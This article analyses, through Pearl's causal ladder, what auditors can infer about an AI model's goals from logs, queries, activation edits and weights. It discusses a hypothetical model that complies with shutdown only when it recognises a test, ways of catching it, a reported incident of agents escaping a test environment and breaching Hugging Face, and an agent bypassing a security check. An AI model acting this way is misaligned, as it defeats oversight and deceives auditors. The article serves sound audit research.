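# What auditors can learn about an AI model's goals from each level of access

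## Pearl's ladder and the kinds of access an auditor can have

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, usually by someone other than its developer, to check whether it meets stated requirements. Some audits measure directly observable properties, such as error rates or differences in treatment between groups. Others examine whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and whether it would still behave well when nobody is checking. How much an auditor can learn about a model's goals depends heavily on what the developer lets them see and change. One auditor may have only a file of past conversations, another may be able to write new prompts, and a third may be able to inspect and alter the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

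The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions into a "causal ladder" of three rungs, which helps clarify what each kind of access is good for. The lowest rung, association, covers what one can learn by watching. The second, intervention, covers what happens when somebody changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. There is a theorem that evidence from a lower rung does not in general answer a question on a higher one.

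Three papers supply the parts needed to apply the ladder to audits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies the access that auditors receive. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, traces the chain of causes from the design of a training run to a model's effects on the world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. None of the three matches the rungs to the levels of access, so the matching here is an inference from their definitions.

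### Two models with the same test record

Suppose an auditor has to judge how two language models respond to an instruction to stop work and hand over to a human. Model A always complies, while model B complies only when it believes that someone is testing it. "Believes" here means only that the network computes an internal value, Z, which is 1 when the input looks like a test and 0 when it does not. Y is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses, so Y = 1 in model A whatever Z is, and Y = Z in model B.

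On every test that B recognises, Z is 1 and both models comply, so their logs are identical no matter how many such tests are run. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues against relying on behavioural tests alone mainly because a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A single refusal would still prove that the model is not A, but no number of recognised tests can prove that it is not B.

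B refuses in ordinary use, and anyone who kept and read the records of that use would notice. But an audit before release has no such records, and a real model of this type might refuse only on rare occasions.

### Structural causal models and the three rungs

Pearl's rungs derive from a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having four parts: a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables inside the model; a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, each of which computes that variable from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. To run the model, one draws values for U and evaluates the functions in order, causes before effects. Models A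 and B fit this form. In both, the input X determines Z through a function f_Z, and each model's own rule then determines Y. The background variables cover whatever decides which input arrives and any randomness in how the model picks its words.

Two dice illustrate how observing a value differs from setting it. If an observer sees that the dice sum to 2, both dice show 1, so the difference between them is certainly 0. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as with no report, because the report doesn't affect the dice.

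Each rung has its own type of expression. The notation below comes from the table of the ladder in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

- **Association, P(y | x):** the probability of y among the cases in which x occurred.
- **Intervention, P(y | do(x)):** the probability of y when someone sets X to x. To compute it, one deletes the function that normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again.
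- **Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′):** the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. To compute it, one keeps only those background values that agree with what happened, makes the replacement, and runs the model on those values.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case in which the rungs lead to very different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients, and none of the others, have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a certain drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks effective. But 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did, so on average the drug lowers survival.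 The records are misleading because doctors mostly gave the drug to people who were likely to survive anyway.

The counterfactual question is what would have happened to particular patients had they been treated differently. Of those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. Of those who went without it and survived, only about 11% would still have survived with it. The doctors had therefore chosen rather well, which neither the raw survival rates nor the trial averages show. No trial could measure these two figures directly, because it would have to treat people whose untreated outcome had already happened. Pearl treats this as the general obstacle to answering counterfactual questions by experiment, since nobody can re-run the experiment on the same subjects without the treatment.

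With Z in place of the drug, the three expressions take the following values for the two models. Among recognised tests, P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) is 1 for both. Under intervention, P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)) is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the model passed a particular test while believing it was being tested, the probability that it would have complied without that belief is also 1 for A and 0 for B.

### What evidence on one rung leaves open

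We need the idea of identifiability to say when evidence settles a question. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives the standard definition. A quantity Q is identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data also have the same value of Q. The models may differ in other ways that the investigator cannot detect, as long as they agree on Q. If two models fit the assumptions and the data but disagree on Q, no amount of further data of the same kind will distinguish them.

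Joshi and colleagues also use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that an investigator cannot distinguish with the interactions available. In their example, a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing are in the same class if the investigator can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up, but a magnet would tell them apart. For an auditor who has only results from tests that the models recognise as tests, A and B are in the same class, and so is any model that complies in tests but does something different from both outside them.

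The causal hierarchy theorem, from Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that lower-rung evidence almost always leaves some higher-rung questions unanswered. A higher rung *collapses* into a lower one for a given model when every model that agrees with the given model on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher rung. The theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no such collapse occurs. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero under a natural way of measuring the space of models, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have probability 0 of being an exception. As a corollary, answering questions on a rung requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one.

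The proof has two parts, and the part separating association from intervention is the stronger one because it has no exceptions. For any model whose variables depend on each other, one can build a second model with exactly the same observed distribution, in which a single hidden background variable drives everything and no variable affects any other. (If the original has no dependence, one can add a causal link that doesn't show up in the observed data.) *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows, by another route, that without assumptions the observed distribution never determines all the effects of interventions.

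Interventional data can sometimes answer a counterfactual question, but only rarely, and Bareinboim and colleagues use an example with two fair coins to show why. The first coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment, and the second affects whether the patient recovers. In one version of the world, all patients recover if the second coin lands heads. In the other, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. In both versions, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, whether one observes them or runs a trial, so even a flawless trial of unlimited size could not distinguish the two. But the versions differ on what would have happened to a treated patient who died, whose second coin must have landed tails. Without the treatment, that patient would still have died in the first version but would have recovered in the second.

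*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures this shortfall for simple networks of n yes-or-no variables. It finds that someone who already has the lower-rung answers can need additional information that grows with the square of n to specify the higher-rung ones. This is a worst-case result for a constructed family of models, and it does not establish how large the shortfall is for a trained language model.

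Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. With added assumptions, data from a lower rung can answer questions on a higher one. If an investigator knows which variables directly affect which, and no unmeasured factor influences two of them at once, then observation alone determines the effect of every intervention. The theorem's "almost all" also does not settle any individual case, because trained networks are not drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Model B is an exception at the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Its rule has no randomness, so an experiment that sets Z to 0 and to 1 also determines the answer to every counterfactual about Z and Y.

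Someone who knows the functions themselves, as in parts of physics, can compute the answers on all three rungs instead of inferring them from data. Researchers who study economies or diseases almost never know the functions, but an auditor who has a network's weights does, at least in one sense.

### What the auditor may see and set

Casper and colleagues distinguish the forms of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each number would alter the output), together with the ability to fine-tune the model,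 or train it further. They also describe a compromise, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the system indirectly but cannot copy the weights. According to their table of methods, test sets and hand-written attacks need only queries, while gradient-based attacks, edits to activations, most work on internal mechanisms and fine-tuning all need access to the inside.

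Their scheme includes outside-the-box access, or documentary access, which covers training data, source code, methods, deployment details and the results of the developer's internal tests, sometimes with technical help from the developer. An auditor can have a great deal of this access without being able to query the model, or the reverse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for assessing the leading AI companies, reports that most third-party evaluators typically have black-box access, meaning they can query a model but see little else. Some investigators have less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external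 investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, which severely restricts an inquiry into why a model did something, because they could not repeat the episode with one detail changed.

The usual labels do not cover this situation, and writers use them inconsistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, calls an investigator grey-box if they have logs, prompts, stored documents and traces of an agent's actions but no access to model internals. Casper and colleagues use grey-box to mean some access to those internals. A company that deploys another firm's model might therefore be a grey-box investigator under the first definition and a black-box auditor under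 the second.

For questions of cause and effect, it is clearer to sort access by what the auditor may *set*.

| What the auditor may set | What the auditor does | A question within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads logs of past inputs, outputs and actions | How often did the model comply in the recorded tests? |
| Inputs | Writes prompts and builds mock environments | Does the model comply when the prompt resembles ordinary use? |
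| Activations | Changes internal values while the model runs | Does the model comply when Z is 0? |
| Weights | Fine-tunes the model or removes parts of it | Does a little further training bring out an ability the model did not show? |
| The training process | Trains again with different data or rewards | Does the same behaviour appear without the suspect data? |

This sorting differs from that of Casper and colleagues at both ends. It adds a level below queries for people who have only logs, and it separates changing a finished model from repeating its training. Repeating the training requires the developer's data and code and may cost as much as the original run. The table leaves out access to documents because documents do not let an auditor set anything.

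An auditor may be able to read a model's activations without being allowed to change them. To test how much such reading helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to do an auditor's job and varied how much of the target model the auditor could read, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. For estimating unfairness between two groups, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access. Access was decisive for catching a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four open language models, reading one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies missing from the auditor's training data.

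Those results count against any simple rule that more access makes a better audit. Goyal and colleagues point out that the results are also lower bounds, because a better method might extract more from the same access. In all three tasks, the auditor reads the model's internals without editing them, so the experiments measure the value of richer association, but not what an auditor gains by intervening inside the network.

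### Choosing an input is already an intervention

An auditor who writes a prompt sets a variable by hand, which is an intervention in Pearl's full sense. With only query access, though, the auditor lacks control over the variables inside the network and those that shaped it. Matching the access levels to the rungs in order (logs to association, queries to intervention, internals to counterfactuals) therefore fails at the second step, because queries allow only some interventions. The access a question requires depends on both its rung and the variable it concerns. P(y | do(x)) for an input, P(y | do(z)) for an internal belief and P(y | do(d)) for a set of training data are all on the intervention rung, but they require three different permissions.

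An auditor can sometimes learn as much from logs, which are on the ladder's bottom rung, as from sending prompts. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* shows that if an outcome depends only on X and on noise that is independent of X, the expected outcome is the same whether we observe X = x or set X = x. A language model's reply depends on its complete input and on the random choices made in sampling words. So if a prompt appears a thousand times in a complete log, the recorded replies are as informative as those an auditor would get by sending it a thousand times. The log has no information on prompts that nobody sent. It is also misleading when it omits part of the input, such as the operator's standing instructions, because those may influence both what users ask and how the model replies.

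The difficulty with A and B is that the tests never reach Z = 0. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data does not close gaps of this type. If some combination of causes never arises in the observed setting, and some permitted intervention would expose the difference, then the worst-case error of any method that learns from observation alone cannot fall below a fixed positive value, however large the sample. In the paper's experiment, image classifiers learned from 60,000 pictures of digits in which ink colour tracked the digit's size. They made no errors on similar held-out pictures. When the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as a rule based purely on ink colour would.

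An auditor with query access can try to get around the gap by disguising tests as ordinary use. If B recognises each disguised test with probability q, independently of the others, it passes all n tests with probability qⁿ. For n = 100, that is 0.37 when q is 0.99 and 0.90 when q is 0.999. If the auditor initially gave A and B even odds, a hundred passes would lower the probability of B from 50% to about 27% in the first case and about 48% in the second. To have a 95% chance of catching B, the auditor needs about 300 disguised tests at q = 0.99 and about 3,000 at q = 0.999.

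This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which favours the auditor. If B notices a habit in how the auditor writes test prompts, it will recognise all hundred tests or none, and the ninety-nine after the first add nothing. The auditor also does not know q and cannot estimate it from passes alone, because A passes every test too. Casper and colleagues raise a related objection to black-box evaluation in general, which is that its results depend on how the evaluators design their inputs, and there are far too many possible inputs to cover.

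An auditor who can edit activations can set Z to 0 directly, without guesswork. A then complies and B refuses, so one run is enough to tell this idealised pair apart. But the auditor has to know where Z is. If the auditor edits another value that merely rises and falls with Z, B still complies and looks just like A. A clumsy edit might also damage the network so badly that A stops complying too. Khanzadeh and colleagues ran into a version of the first problem. Their method certifies a network's behaviour under a range of interventions, assuming that the true account of the network is among the candidates. In some networks the computation bypassed a unit that every candidate account relied on, so certificates covering that unit could be void without any outward sign. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of those certificates.

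An auditor with all the weights has every function in the structural causal model, at the level of single activations, and can compute the result of any edit to any run. Every question at that level is therefore identifiable in principle. But "the model believes it is being tested" is a claim about a higher-level concept, and someone has to establish which pattern among perhaps billions of numbers should be called Z. The theorem limits white-box audits chiefly at this step of translating activations into concepts, which is the main concern of Joshi and colleagues.

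Counterfactuals do not belong to any single level of access either. Pearl's obstacle was that nobody can rerun a patient's life, but a language model can be rerun on the same input, with the same random choices and one thing changed. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, observe in a general setting that even a counterfactual with a clear mathematical definition may be unavailable to an experimenter, depending on what the experimenter can do to a single unit. Experimenters can do more to a neural network than to most subjects, which makes its counterfactuals unusually accessible.

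An auditor who has only the finished text doesn't know the random choices that went into it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer possible values for them. A language model gives each possible next word a score. The method adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to every score and picks the word with the highest total. This reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly, and once the noise is fixed, the text is fully determined. Given an existing text, one can then draw noise values consistent with it, edit the model, and replay the same noise through the edited version to estimate what the text would have been.

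The method rests on an assumption that no output can test, because other ways of sampling words give the same probabilities under every intervention but different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in models of choice. An auditor who can rerun the developer's own sampler with the original random seed doesn't need the assumption, so the seed is surprisingly valuable to log. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, they found that edits meant to be narrow had wide effects. For instance, changing how a model handled gender altered completions unrelated to gender. An average over many fresh outputs can hide such side effects, but pairing each text with its own counterfactual reveals them.

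### Three things that a claim about a goal can mean

"The model has goal G" may be a prediction that the model will act in ways that tend to bring about G, even in settings nobody has tried yet. It may be a claim that some state inside the network represents G and drives what the model does. Or it may be a claim about origin, that a particular feature of training gave the model this goal. People often mix up these claims in ordinary talk, which usually does little harm when they are talking about humans, but an auditor needs different evidence for each.

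Apollo Research's framework works backwards from the effects of an AI system to their causes. The first cause is the system's behaviour, meaning what it actually does and in which context. Behaviour depends on the system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities open to it, such as an internet connection, and on its capabilities and propensities, which are everything it could do and what it tends to do. Those capabilities and propensities depend on the system's mechanistic structure, the function that the trained network implements. Learning produced that structure from computation and training data, in a training run that people designed under the rules of some institution. The framework proposes five categories of audit to cover this chain: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of security, deployment, training design and governance.

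Apollo Research wrote the framework with catastrophic risks in mind and does not use it to sort claims about goals, but its categories closely match the three kinds of claim. The predictive claim concerns propensities, the internal claim concerns mechanistic structure, and the claim about origin concerns learning and the design of training. Affordances make the predictive claim harder to establish than it sounds. A model that gains internet access is in a new setting even if its weights have not changed, so Apollo Research recommends an audit of any proposal to change what a system can reach.

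The claim that model B "does not really aim to comply" can be a prediction or a claim about its internals. As a prediction, it means that B will refuse in ordinary use. This is a claim about P(y | do(x)) for inputs of a kind that the tests did not include, and it can be true and well supported even if nobody has located Z. As an internal claim, it means that Z controls Y, which is a claim about P(y | do(z)). Suppose a model C also complies in every test so far and refuses everywhere else, but responds to the date in the prompt and computes nothing like a belief about testing. The predictions for B and C are the same except in a test with a different date, where only C refuses.

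The origin of B's rule is a fact about the network's history, not about the finished network. B might have picked up the rule from training that rewarded compliance only in recognisable tests, or an employee might have planted it. Both histories could in principle produce exactly the same weights. The two networks would then have the same activations and respond identically to every prompt and edit, so an auditor with complete white-box access could not tell which history was the true one. Training records can help answer that question, and so can new training runs, though the runs mostly answer a more general one. By training several models without the suspect data, an auditor can estimate what data of that sort tends to produce, P(y | do(d)). Whether *this* model would have turned out otherwise is a counterfactual about a single run. To test it, the auditor would have to repeat that run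 with the same starting weights, data order and random choices, leaving out only the suspect part.

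## Predicting an agent in a new setting from its past behaviour

Auditors often want to know what an agent will do in a setting that its record does not cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far behaviour alone can support such a prediction, under assumptions that favour the auditor. The agent chooses as if it consulted a world model, which the paper represents as a structural causal model without claiming that anything inside the agent looks like one. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the auditor knows the utility because the records include it. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each possible decision in the observed setting. An agent trained in that setting by reinforcement learning might come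 close to this. The auditor also has unlimited data on the results of every decision, including those the agent rarely takes.

Even so, the records are often not enough to predict the agent's next choice. An auditor can infer from them what the agent expects from each decision in the old setting, but not what it expects when something else changes too. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this kind of gap.

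### One medical agent, two world models

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient ends up healthy and 0 otherwise, and the system tries to maximize the average of Y. Z, which stood for a belief about testing in the earlier example, now stands for the patient's blood pressure and is also 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the records do not distinguish. Types 1 and 4 have Z = 1, and the others have Z = 0.

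Suppose a hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds Z at 1 for everybody. The paper gives equations for two world models, M1 and M2. These equations give the following outcomes for each type of patient, with treatment 0 before the slash and treatment 1 after it.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Healthy in the usual setting (M1 and M2) | Healthy with Z held at 1 (M1) | Healthy with Z held at 1 (M2) |
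|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share healthy | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the records exactly, so a grounded agent could be using either. In the usual setting, treatment 1 is better under both models, by 0.6 to 0.4. With Z held at 1, treatment 1 is still better under M1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under M2, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, and nobody has seen those patients with Z = 1.

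### When the records rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible world models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the auditor can rule out every decision but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the new setting holds a variable Z at some value z. It compares the worst that one decision could do with the best that another could do. Let c stand for whatever the agent knows about the case before deciding, and let P_d be the recorded probabilities under decision d. If Y is always 0 or 1, the expected utility of d in the new setting must lie between these two values:

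Low(d) = P_d(Y = 1, c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

High(d) = (P_d(Y = 1, c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

The auditor can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d has Low(d) > High(d*). If no d meets this condition, one can always build two world models that fit the records but differ on which decision is better. 1 − P_d(z) is the share of recorded cases in which Z had a value other than z. Low(d) is calculated as if those cases would all go badly in the new setting, and High(d) as if they would all go well.

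The medical agent knows nothing about the patient in advance, so c drops out and the denominators equal 1. With Z held at 1, treatment 1 yields at least 0.4, from types 1 and 4, and at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Treatment 0 yields at least 0.2 and at most 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, its value in M2, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. The records do raise these lower limits, since without them either figure could be −1.

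Different records could have ruled out treatment 0. Suppose a share p of patients have Z = 1 under either treatment, and among them treatment 1 works at a rate s₁ and treatment 0 at a rate s₀. The theorem then rules out treatment 0 if s₁ − s₀ > (1 − p)/p. When p is 0.9, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough. When p is 0.4, as in the example, the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. No difference is large enough when p is a half or less. So with no further assumptions, the new condition must already have held in most of the recorded cases. This is discouraging for an auditor, because the settings that cause most concern, such as an agent gaining control of its own monitoring, are usually rare in the records or missing from them.

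The change may also be less specific than "Z is now 1". Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent and the auditor know only that something about Z has changed, no record can rule out any decision. The auditor can do better if both know how common each value of Z is in the new setting, though the bounds Bellot and colleagues derive for that case may be wider than necessary.

### Loosening and tightening the assumptions

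Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded or to maximise exactly the utility in the records. The next table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment in the medical example as Bellot and colleagues change the assumptions.

| What the auditor assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known utility, Z held at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
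| The agent maximises a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z is 1 for 90% of the new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

The figures for imperfect grounding come from random sampling of nearby probabilities. A direct calculation gives slightly lower values, −0.6 and −0.9. The proxy is the agent's own notion of health, and the auditor assumes that this proxy agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when the real measure shows a healthy patient. Without an assumption like this, both figures fall to −1. An agent might also ignore small differences in utility. The auditor can then rule out a decision only if its disadvantage exceeds the smallest difference the agent acts on.

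Extra knowledge can tighten the bounds. If the auditor has records from several settings in which someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables, the bounds are at least as tight as those from one setting. They also tighten if a measured variable accounts for every hidden influence that blood pressure and health share. An auditor of a deployed system may know a lot about such influences, so the example's wide bounds may not be typical.

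The agents in these theorems have no rules except to maximise utility. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent never to take certain actions, however useful, would change what an auditor could predict. The theorems also leave out what the agent says about its plans, because its words may not match its later actions.

### What the agent expects about harm and fairness

An auditor might want to know whether an agent's decisions are fair or harmful according to its own world model. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of fairness. A decision is fair to a person if, according to the agent's world model, the expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The *fairness gap* is the difference between the two expected utilities.

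An auditor can learn almost nothing about this gap from behaviour. Suppose people in one group do well 70% of the time after a certain decision. A grounded agent could believe that, had they been in the other group, they would have done well anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. The gap is that counterfactual rate minus 70%, so it can be anything from −70 to 30 percentage points. The range always includes zero, so the auditor can never show that the agent expects its decision to be unfair. It is also always 100 points wide, so the auditor can never show that the gap is close to zero. The records do narrow the range if the gap is instead defined by intervention, comparing outcomes when someone sets group membership by hand and holds everything else fixed.

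Harm is easier to bound. The paper defines a decision as harming a patient if the patient is not healthy under it but would have been healthy under the alternative. The inequality printed in the paper bounds a different event, in which both decisions turn out well. By the standard bounds, the probability of harm as defined is at least the alternative's success rate minus the chosen decision's success rate, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of the alternative's success rate and the chosen decision's failure rate. Going by the overall recovery rates of 60% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0, an agent that prescribes treatment 1 might expect to harm anywhere from none to 40% of patients, compared with treatment 0.

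### When the auditor does not know the goal

So far the auditor has known what the agent is trying to maximise, but an audit of a model's goals has to find that out. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The observer watches an agent in a known environment and looks for a reward function (a rule that gives each step a number) that would make the agent's behaviour optimal or close to it. Many reward functions usually fit, even if the observer has perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

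*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which reward functions are consistent with each of several kinds of evidence. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The agent therefore has no reason to change its behaviour, even though the rewards for single steps may look completely different.

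Chance is another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to state A half the time and to state B otherwise. A reward of 1 in each state has the same average as a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B, so both reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to B, its reward is 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, and different actions may now be optimal under the two functions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if some actions have different outcome probabilities in the new environment, then for any choice of expected rewards for those actions, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old evidence. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to.

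An agent that makes some mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect one. Optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best, so the rewards for the other actions could take any values that keep those actions worse. If the agent instead picks better actions more often, according to a formula the observer knows, the observer can also use the frequencies to work out how much better those actions are, and only the two ambiguities above remain.

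Ambiguity about an agent's reward function does no harm if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the question being asked. Any reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the agent's own is enough to copy the agent in the same environment, but it is generally not enough for an auditor to predict what the agent will do in a different one.

### Letting the observer choose the environments

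Ambiguity about an agent's goals shrinks greatly if the observer can choose the environments in which it acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity concerns how the reward is written. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent does, so Amin and Singh see no point in resolving it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer has not yet seen the agent in an environment where two different goals would lead to different behaviour.

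They illustrate the second kind with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that happens to lie on that path. Moving the walls can show which. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that it values y and roughly how much relative to x.

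If the observer can build any environment at all from a fixed set of d states, a short procedure finds the reward of every state to within an error ε:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

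A single environment can contain many of these choices at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 are enough.

Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version in which the observer could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5 even for the best method. After 25 mazes, it was about 0.27 if each maze was chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and at best about 0.97 if the mazes were chosen at random.

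Other work supports the idea that observing an agent under varied conditions helps. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent's behaviour includes some randomness, an observer can recover its reward from two sufficiently different environments, or from the same environment under two different discount factors. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the approach for human experts, whose time is expensive, by choosing a sequence of environments for them to act in.

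These results show how useful it is for an auditor to set inputs as well as read logs. But they assume the agent behaves optimally and pursues the same reward in every environment the auditor builds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. For example, an agent that can tell an artificial environment from a real one might pursue a different reward in each.

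### Ruling out a dangerous action without finding the goal

One reply is that an auditor only needs to show that the agent will not take a particular dangerous action, without identifying its goal or even its world model. Bellot and colleagues make this point about weak predictability, which would be an important safety guarantee if the decision it rules out were the unsafe one.

Their theorem shows what that would require. Suppose an agent can finish a job by an approved route or by bypassing a security check, and the new setting will have heavy network traffic, as did 95% of past cases. In those cases the approved route worked 90% of the time and the bypass 50%. In the new setting, the approved route's probability of success is then at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the bypass's is at most 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525. An agent that meets the assumptions will not use the bypass, whatever else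 its world model contains. But auditors can learn the bypass's success rate only if somebody has recorded attempts at it, perhaps in a simulation.

The reply also works to some extent when the reward is uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that fit the evidence the *feasible set*. Each new piece of evidence either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. Most methods pick one reward function from the set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, and they calculate that loss. If it is too large, the user knows the evidence is inadequate for the purpose.

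An auditor could apply the same reasoning to an agent's choices, and rule out an action only if it is worse than some alternative under every remaining combination of reward function and world model. But Amin and Singh note that no experiment can exclude a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything. The auditor therefore has to assume that the agent cares about something, which seems a modest assumption and much easier to defend than a claim to know the exact goal. The reply is sound, but it is strongest for settings much like those in the records, where an auditor needs it less.

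### Adding probes to behaviour

When an agent makes a bad move, it may be pursuing a different goal, or the expected goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Behaviour often fits both explanations. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate them by reading this picture from the agent's activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a marked goal in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. Each prompt contained a complete text map of the grid.

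The researchers first studied only the agent's behaviour. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It could also fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might reasonably wonder whether the agent had a second goal.

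The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, while a simpler linear probe got only 39% right on the 11 × 11 grids. The decoded maps showed walls poorly, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

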